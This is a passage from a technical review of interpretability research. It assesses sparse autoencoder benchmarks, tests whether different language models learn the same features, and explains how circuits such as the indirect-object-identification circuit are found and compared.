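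The measures agreed more when the SAEs were very different. Chanin followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training, and the measures tended to rank the four in a similar order (an average rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Among the Matryoshka variants, the average was 0.08. Most published improvements to SAEs are small changes, like those between the Matryoshka variants.

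The longer training runs also showed a worse problem with SCR and TPP. An SAE should improve as it trains, but with 50 or more latents removed, TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at SCR's standard setting of 10 latents.

### Checking the scores against known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Nobody has a list of Gemma's true features, so nobody can check directly whether SAEs with higher scores have found more of them. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from features they chose.

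The standard dataset has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Most belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Some features tend to occur together, and a few are much more common than the rest. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents by design, because researchers think real models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

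Because the true features are known, two scores can measure quality directly. One pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarity between each pair's directions. The other, F1, penalizes latents that are active without their feature or inactive when it is present.

Several results match those from real models. Matryoshka SAEs again did best on both quality scores despite poor reconstruction, with a top F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with labels reached 0.97 on the same activations. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor quality scores. These SAEs choose their latents one at a time, picking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the features' directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but matched the true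 features even less.

Chanin then used this dataset to check the SAEBench measures. He trained 35 SAEs on it, built artificial versions of the sparse probing, SCR and TPP tasks, and measured how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs matched their true quality. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with a rank correlation with the direction score of between 0.48 and 0.87 for features within the SAEs' reach. But its scores top out early. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

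TPP's correlation with the direction score was −0.03 at the standard setting. It rose to 0.42 when the task used rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to have learned, though they shouldn't have been able to score well on that task. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores when 500 were removed. Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at the standard setting. He recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

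This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five tests on which they stood out. The results on artificial data still support them, but they did worse than TopK SAEs on another artificial dataset. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent of them, and Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. This dataset lacked the hierarchy among features that Matryoshka SAEs exploit.

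The two datasets favour different architectures, and there is no way to tell which one Gemma resembles more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has, how strongly those features correlate or how deep the hierarchies go. They also assume that every feature is a single direction, which rules out features such as the circular representation of weekdays in GPT-2. They therefore describe their benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed on a language model. An SAE that passes could still fail on real activations, which may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate.

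### Random dictionaries as a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on real activations with SAEs whose training they restricted. The first restricted version fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. The second fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each latent. The third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU SAEs for variance explained and BatchTopK SAEs for the other rows.

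| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder soft-frozen | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores don't show that an SAE has found a model's features. The evidence is strongest for sparse probing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will probably track any given concept fairly well by chance.

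The match on RAVEL and reconstruction depends on the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen perpendicular direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so it can turn a long way towards a real feature. Freezing the decoder completely lowers the RAVEL score by more than 0.1, far more than the noise Chanin measured.

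In a related check that helps explain the pattern, Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder directions so that each latent had the wrong one. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores changed by at most 0.001, because neither test uses the decoder. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell from 0.21 to zero. A researcher who wants to steer a model with an SAE's latents therefore needs a test like RAVEL, since an SAE could score perfectly on sparse probing and automated interpretability with every steering direction wrong.

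He also found that an encoder with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.74 on sparse probing, compared with 0.86 for the trained one. The useful range of this test therefore starts at about 0.74, well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### Comparing SAEs with other methods

SAEBench compares SAEs only with each other. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests different kinds of method on the same tasks. It has four tasks, five models and two tracks.

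The first track is for methods that find circuits. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, entrants submit either several circuits of different sizes or an importance score for every component. The benchmark measures faithfulness, which is how well a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, and scores each method by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. This stops a method from winning just by including most of the model. The best-performing methods were attribution, which estimates how much each component affects the output, and mask optimisation, which learns which components the model can do without.

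The second track tests methods that find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the country a city belongs to. Entrants submit a location and a "featurizer", a function that splits the activation there into parts. The benchmark changes the relevant part and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn which part of the activation carries the variable, performed best. SAE latents did no better than the model's raw neurons.

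Entrants to the competition later improved on the results in both tracks. In the circuit track, they did better by combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects. In the other track, nonlinear featurizers brought substantial gains, so the original ranking partly reflected which methods people had tried by then.

A second benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests whether methods can detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model towards it. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were worse at steering than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than a difference of averages computed in the same way as the refusal direction.

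Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result understated how well SAEs perform. The benchmark does not specify how to choose and label the latent for each concept. When they used labelled data for this step, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. The original score therefore measured the choice and labelling of latents as much as the SAEs themselves. They also report that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, contrary to earlier work.

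### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority because of what the title of its progress update called "negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks". Chanin summarises the main test as a safety-relevant probing task whose results agreed with the steering result of Wu and colleagues and a finding by Kantamneni and colleagues, both from the same year. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, even when data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. The team didn't abandon SAEs. The Gemma Scope 2 paper came out later that year, and all six people who wrote it had also signed the update.

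Later papers respond to this kind of evidence differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that SAEs also lose to supervised classifiers on artificial data whose features are linear directions by design. They attribute this to the SAEs' architecture and training, which researchers can improve, rather than to the idea that models represent features as directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

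Jørgensen and Hansen reply most directly but also concede the most. If an SAE needs labelled examples to steer well, a researcher who has those examples could use LoRA or a difference of averages instead. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might reveal features nobody thought to look for. None of these benchmarks measures that, because each supplies the concepts in advance or starts from latents the SAE has already learned.

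### Do rankings carry over to other models?

Most SAEBench scores aren't suitable for comparing one model with another, as Karvonen and colleagues warn on the benchmark's website. Loss recovered is a simple example. It is defined as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Suppose H is 2.5 and H* is 2.7 in two models, so the SAE does the same damage in both. If H₀ is 12.5 in the first model and 6.5 in the second, the scores are 0.98 and 0.95. The SAE for the second model looks worse only because that model copes better without the activation.

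Tests based on concepts have a similar problem, because a low score may mean that the model represents the concept poorly. Chanin's noise measurements included SAEs for three models, each with five runs:

| SAE | sae-probes, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16K latents | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.820 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65K latents | 0.763 | 0.722 | 0.839 |
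| Llama 3.1 8B, 32K latents | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.860 |
| GPT-2 small, 32K latents | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.868 |

The smaller Gemma dictionary scores higher than the Llama one on sae-probes and lower on sparse probing, although both tests measure how well a single latent can detect a concept. Both gaps are larger than the noise, so the order depends on which datasets the test uses. GPT-2 scores lowest of the three on both probing tests and highest on interpretability, but this doesn't show that it has the clearest features.

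Even if scores don't carry over between models, the ranking of methods might. For example, if Matryoshka SAEs beat TopK SAEs on Gemma, they might also beat them on Llama. The evidence is thin and mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found that trends in reconstruction were consistent between Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, but trends in SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differed substantially, and the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared on Pythia. They suspect that Pythia is too small to represent professions and demographics robustly. SCR's unreliability is another possible explanation. When Chanin varied how often and how strongly the features in his artificial data were active, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

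The audit has a similar gap, because Chanin tested how well the scores separate SAEs only on Gemma 2 2B, although the amount of noise was similar across the three models in the table. SAEBench can't run RAVEL on the other models, because the prompts and entities were chosen for Gemma 2 2B. The RAVEL test also stops with an error in version 5.6.2 of the transformers library, because of the same kind of change to layer outputs that broke the Llama patching script. MIB covers more models, but Mueller and colleagues emphasise an overall ranking, and DAS could come first overall without coming first in every model.

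A team choosing an SAE architecture for Llama can't yet rely on a ranking from Gemma 2 2B. It would have to train each candidate on Llama with several seeds, score them with tests that passed Chanin's checks, and see whether scores differ more between architectures than between seeds.

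## Do different models learn the same features?

Benchmarks score a dictionary or a method on one model at a time. To find out whether two models learn the same features, researchers have to compare the features directly.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across many different models, a claim known as universality. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain how this claim affects the choice of research methods. If it is largely true, researchers could build a kind of periodic table of circuits to consult whenever a new model comes out. If every model works differently, detailed manual study of one model is a poor use of effort, and automated methods make more sense.

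The word "analogous" doesn't specify how similar the features have to be. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) distinguished a strong form of universality, in which similarly trained models develop the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they share general principles but implement them differently. Under the strong form, Llama and Gemma would each have a latent for "Monday" that is active on the same words. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) applies the weak form to the geometry of feature space, where it requires only similar relations between features. For example, "Monday" would be closer to "Tuesday" than to "violin" in both models.

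### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues tested the strong form on single neurons. They ran five copies of GPT-2, which differed only in random seed, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they looked for the most similar neuron in each of the other copies. They measured similarity with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two neurons' activations rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when there is no linear relation.

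To correct for chance matches, they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the resulting correlation. For example, if a neuron's best matches in the other four copies have an average correlation of 0.75, and the best random mixtures average 0.15, its excess correlation is 0.60. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or just over 1 per cent. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and about 4 per cent in GPT-2 small. The models compared in each case had the same architecture and training data, so models from different developers would probably share even fewer neurons.

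The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. The most common kind was active on one particular word or word fragment, and others tracked a token's position, a grammatical property or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most to that letter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of such neurons remain universal later in training, and that ablating them significantly worsens the model's predictions. Most of the network's neurons, however, have no counterpart in other models.

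### Matching latents after training

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so two models could share many features without sharing neurons. Researchers therefore moved to comparing SAE latents. The usual method is post-hoc matching, which pairs the latents of separately trained dictionaries:

1. Run both models on the same text and record each latent's activation on every token.
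2. Correlate every latent in dictionary A with every latent in dictionary B.
3. Pair each latent in A with the one in B that correlates with it most, and discard unsuitable pairs.
4. List the paired decoder directions in the same order and compare their geometry.

The first three steps test the strong form of universality, and the fourth tests the weak form.

Take two dictionaries with three latents each, and six tokens:

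| Latent | Oslo | Rome | May | June | rain | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| b1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| b2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The correlations are:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −0.46 | 0.93 | −0.39 |
| a2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.85 |
| a3 | 0.93 | −0.46 | −0.39 |

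This pairs the city latents (a1 and b2), the month latents (a2 and b3) and the weather latents (a3 and b1). None of the correlations reaches 1, because paired latents activate on the same tokens but with different strengths.

Now suppose model A's activations have two entries and model B's have three. The decoder directions are a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1) and a3 = (0.6, 0.8) in A, and b2 = (0, 0, 1), b3 = (1, 0, 0) and b1 = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) in B. The angle between a1 and b2 is undefined, but the distances within each model can be compared:

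| Distance between | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| City and month | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| City and weather | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Month and weather | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares these two lists of distances, usually by rank. The distances have the same rank order in both lists, so the score is 1. Pairing the latents by number instead (a1 with b1, and so on) would have given a score of −0.5.

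The other common measure is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It reduces each set of directions to the few dimensions along which they vary most. It then finds the weighted sums of A's coordinates and of B's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the pairs, and averages the best correlations. SVCCA is more lenient than RSA because it ignores stretching as well as rotation. With only three pairs, it is too lenient to be useful. If it keeps two dimensions per model, every possible pairing gets a score of 1, whether or not it is correct. Researchers therefore compare each score with the score for randomly shuffled pairs.

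### What can distort a match

The correlations in step 2 need one activation from each model for every token, so both models must split the text into the same tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "snowfall" whole and the other splits it into "snow" and "fall", the two lists of activations don't line up. The basic method therefore can't compare Gemma with Llama or Qwen. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by aligning spans of text.

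Matching several latents to the same partner can inflate the number of matches, both between models and between two dictionaries for the same model. Lan and colleagues compared layer 3 of Pythia 70M with layer 5 of Pythia 160M. After they removed pairs for punctuation and similar tokens, 8,170 of 32,768 latents still had a partner. That number fell to 4,796 when each partner could be used only once.

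Frequent tokens can create false matches too. A model often gathers information about a sentence at its punctuation. In an example from Lan and colleagues, one latent is active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" and another is active on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!". The first may represent names and the second food, but matching by activation could pair them because both respond to exclamation marks.

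Such pairs add to the number of matches, but they mostly lowered the geometry scores in Lan and colleagues' experiments, presumably because wrongly paired directions don't tend to line up. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, removing pairs for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens made no difference. A high geometry score may therefore describe only the small part of the dictionary left after filtering, so interpreting it requires knowing the share of pairs kept.

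### Comparisons within a model family

Lan and colleagues used published SAEs for their main comparisons and trained their own on Pythia 70M for two of the controls. The share of pairs kept is the share left after filtering.

| Comparison | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat | 12 and 12 | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | Typically 20% | 0.70 | 0.195 |
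| Llama 3 8B chat and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 | – |
| Pythia 70M, two SAE seeds | Same layer | About 2–4% | 0.38 on average | – |
| Pythia 70M, trained and random weights | All | About 1% | Very low | Very low |

For the two sizes of Gemma 2, shuffled pairs scored only 0.009 on SVCCA and 0.0004 on RSA, so the similarity between the models' features isn't due to chance. Middle layers were the most similar, and the first layer's similarity never differed significantly from chance.

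The control with random weights is weaker than it looks because its SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the published Pythia SAEs. Comparisons between SAEs trained this briefly kept only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs, even when the models themselves were fully trained. The control's 1 per cent should therefore be compared with 2 to 4 per cent, not with 20 per cent. The short training also explains why two seeds on one model scored lower than two different Gemma models.

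Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that were active on words for the same concept. The number of latents is in brackets.

| Concept | Pythia 70M and 160M, SVCCA | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (24) | 0.60 (35) |
| Countries | 0.72 (32) | 0.39 (21) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (126) | 0.54 (105) |
| Time | 0.59 (228) | 0.46 (228) |
| Nature | 0.50 (46) | 0.30 (51) |
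| People and roles | 0.50 (31) | 0.66 (36) |

All of these beat shuffled pairs except countries in the Gemma comparison, where the p-value was 0.07. Emotions score high in both columns, but people and roles come first for Gemma and joint last for Pythia. Two pairs of models aren't enough to say which concepts are the most universal.

The scores for shuffled pairs suggest that SVCCA captures little of the geometry here. They average 0.05 for 228 latents and 0.15 for 24, about the same as correlating two random lists of those lengths (roughly 0.8/√n). Averaging over several fitted dimensions would give shuffled pairs higher scores, so the published values probably compare a single main dimension per model, although Lan and colleagues don't say so. RSA scores, which use all the distances, are much lower. But even a base model and its own chat version reach only 0.25 on RSA, so the low scores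 may partly reflect differences between the dictionaries.

The small amount of text is another limitation. Lan and colleagues matched latents on 22,500 tokens for Gemma and 30,000 for Pythia, both fewer than the number of latents in a Pythia dictionary. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would appear only two or three times, so a couple of coincidences could give it a high correlation with an unrelated latent. Tripling the text for Pythia gave similar results, which makes the overall scores more credible but doesn't show that individual pairs are correctly matched.

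### A transformer and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared two more dissimilar models, Pythia 160M and a Mamba model of similar size, on a larger text sample of 1 million tokens. Mamba has no attention and instead keeps a running state that it updates at each token. The two models share a tokenizer and training data, so post-hoc matching works. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models, and for each Pythia latent they found the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba.

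They also measured how much latents differ when the architecture stays the same:

| Compared with the Pythia latents | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAEs from another seed, on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The first row is the same-model baseline that a cross-model comparison needs. The correlation with Mamba is 0.26 below a perfect match, but 0.19 of that gap appears even when both dictionaries describe the same model. Changing the architecture as well as the seed seems to lower the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed alone. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Each Pythia latent therefore had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the other Pythia model, which makes a good match easier to find.

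A direct comparison of neurons in the two architectures found almost no similarity, so the result depends heavily on whether neurons or SAE features are compared. Wang and colleagues repeated the SAE comparison with RWKV, another model without attention, and got similar but slightly lower results.

More than 30 per cent of Pythia latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple latents that activate on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Latents for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and latents with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o's complexity ratings for the latents showed the same trend.

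Single-token matches are weak evidence for universality. Both models receive the same tokens, so an SAE could learn a latent for "(" from the input alone, and SAEs trained on transformers with random weights do learn such latents. Wang and colleagues didn't include a random-weight control, but they subtracted each latent's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba, which removes much of the advantage that simple latents have. The difference was close to zero for more than 60 per cent of latents. A complex latent that matches poorly in Mamba usually matches about as poorly in the second Pythia model.

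Matching latents tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba. Wang and colleagues found the strongest matches in the early layers, where simple latents are common, whereas Lan and colleagues found the most similarity in the middle layers. These results are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured how well individual latents match, while Lan and colleagues measured the geometry of filtered pairs.

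### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they report that larger vision and language models match more closely in which inputs they represent as similar.

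They measured this with mutual nearest neighbours. For each captioned image in a collection, this method finds the ten most similar images according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. If two items appear in both lists, the score for that image is 0.2. The overall score is the average over all images. This score depends only on which inputs are close together, not on individual features, so two models could score 1 and still have quite different latents. Even if the hypothesis is right, it therefore supports only the weak form of universality. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) adds that dictionary methods need the further assumption that the shared representation is sparse.

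Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the original test was too easy. It used only 1,024 image-caption pairs. In such a small collection, the closest available match for a photo of a car may simply be the only other vehicle, so both models choose it. Among millions of images, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues measured agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters:

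| Collection | Ten neighbours | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The lower scores are still thousands of times higher than chance, which is ten in 15 million for the first column. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would match at every level of detail. Agreement held up when they compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, rather than a fixed number of neighbours. So the two models group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Stronger language models also tended to align better with vision models, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

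A second critique, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), concerns measures of global similarity, which can rise with network size. According to Koepke and colleagues' summary, correcting for this removed most of the evidence of global convergence but left the agreement between neighbours. They suspect this remaining agreement is the same coarse overlap they found, because the test also used small collections.

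These critiques apply less strongly to comparisons between language models. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. Gemma and Llama could therefore resemble each other in much finer detail than a language model and a vision model do.

### Same concepts, different processing

Two models with similar representations may still reason differently. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several levels at which models can agree, including what information they represent, how they process it, and what output they produce. Agreement at one level doesn't imply agreement at another. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks remained functionally compatible even though their internal representations were misaligned. The opposite case, in which models represent the same things but process them differently, is harder to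 detect from similarity scores. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, possibly one based on how the system uses it in a task.

Wilam (2026) reports a possible example of the opposite case in *What, Where, and How*, which compares two coding models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For each of 58 Python concepts, such as the `for` loop, he collected the neurons active in every prompt containing the concept. He then removed those also active when the same word appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name. The concept's score is the fraction of neurons left. If 100 neurons respond to real loops and 80 of them also respond to the word "for" in a comment, the score is 0.2.

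The two models broadly agreed on which concepts had high scores, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for 57 concepts in Rust. But the scores peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The number of neurons responding to simple Python keywords such as `import` spiked at layers 2 and 3 in Qwen but began to climb only around layer 10 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that models share content but organise the computation differently.

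Wilam's data only partly support that conclusion. He used the same cutoff in every layer of both models, counting a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, even though activation scales can differ greatly between models. A difference in scale could move the peak to another layer without any difference in processing. The agreement is in how concepts rank, so it doesn't show that the models represent `for` in the same way. Part of the ranking may come from the programming languages, since Wilam finds that keywords with fewer other uses tend to have higher scores.

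### Which form does the evidence support?

The strong form isn't true of neurons, and the evidence supports it for only a limited range of latents. Latents for single tokens recur reliably, even between a transformer and Mamba, but that may reflect the text as much as the models. More complex latents often lack a close match in another model, but they often lack one in a second dictionary for the same model too, so this doesn't refute the strong form. Two models could share a feature that one of the dictionaries failed to learn.

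The weak form has better support, at least for coarse structure in closely related models. There is also some evidence from less closely related models, as Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which come from three developers. The geometry scores are less convincing evidence of detailed similarity, because the RSA values are low and the scores cover only a small share of the latents.

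Lan and colleagues stayed within model families, and Wang and colleagues chose models trained on the same text, so neither study tests models that differ in both developer and training data. Ognev and colleagues matched separately trained SAEs across Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, but only as a baseline for a dictionary trained on all four models. That dictionary's latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of the separate SAEs. A researcher who finds a refusal latent in Llama therefore has little basis for expecting the same latent in Gemma. It is more reasonable to expect that Gemma also separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but the researcher would have to find where it does so and test by intervention whether it uses that distinction to refuse.

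## Do different models use the same circuit for the same task?

Two models that represent the same features may still use different steps to get from the prompt to the answer. Circuit research is the study of those steps. A circuit's components are usually MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer). Its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another through the residual stream.

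The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task in the first Murano reproduction. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main steps are:

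1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came after it.
2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the last token.
3. Name mover heads copy the name they attend to. The inhibition signal turns their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

### Finding a circuit

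The search usually starts as the Murano reproduction did, by patching one head's output at a time from a corrupted prompt into the normal run. A typical corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "John". A head matters for the task if the patch causes a large drop in the logit difference, which is the output score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

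A head can affect the output directly or through later heads. Path patching separates the two by holding later components at their original values, except for the ones under study. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used path patching to work backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that influence those, and so on. For IOI, this leads from the name movers to the inhibition heads, then to the heads that detect the repeated name.

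Each patch needs its own run of the model, so patching many components takes a lot of compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 attention heads and MLPs in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. Models have far more edges, the connections between components. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports around a million in Llama 3.1 8B.

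Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. If a component's output is z in the normal run and z′ in the corrupted run, and m is the logit difference, then edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of the patch as

(z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

The second factor is the gradient, or how quickly m changes with z. The estimate is inaccurate if the gradient varies between z and z′. Suppose m = min(z, 2), with z = 4 and z′ = 0. The patch lowers m from 2 to 0, but the gradient at z = 4 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

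*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. In the example, the gradients at 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −4 gives the true effect, −2.

The last step is to keep the highest-scoring edges. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance with at most 5 per cent of its edges.

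### Faithfulness and overlap

MIB's circuit track scores circuits by their faithfulness, which researchers measure by corrupting everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m(G) is the logit difference for the full model, m(C) is the one for the circuit alone, and m(∅) is the one with every component corrupted. If these are 3, 1.8 and −3, then f = 4.8/6 = 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model.

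Overlap measures how similar two circuits are. The usual score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges (or components) that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, the index is 60/140, or 0.43.

A circuit can overlap heavily with a good one and still fail to do the task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90 per cent of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. The circuit presumably lacked a connection the signal has to pass through, or included others that cancelled the signal. The equivalent EAP circuit reached only 51 per cent faithfulness on Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

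### Why head 9.9 has no counterpart with the same number

In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is a name mover, which belongs to the last step of the algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found that the head with the same number in GPT-2 medium is an induction head, which belongs to the first step.

Head numbers are as arbitrary as SAE latent numbers, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, while GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads.

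Researchers therefore have to match heads by function. A name mover should attend to "Mary" from the last token, its output should raise the score of whatever it attends to, and patching it should lower the logit difference. In GPT-2 medium, heads 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 behave like this. They are at a similar relative depth to head 9.9 in GPT-2 small.

Heads with the same functional label, such as "negative mover", can have opposite effects on the answer in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative movers lower Mary's score, which makes the answer worse. The negative mover in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends only to "John" and lowers John's score instead, and it contributes more to the right answer than any other head. Tigges and colleagues found that similar heads in Pythia also help.

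### The same steps in larger models and later in training

Apart from this difference, Merullo and colleagues found the whole IOI circuit again in GPT-2 medium, with heads of every type in the original.

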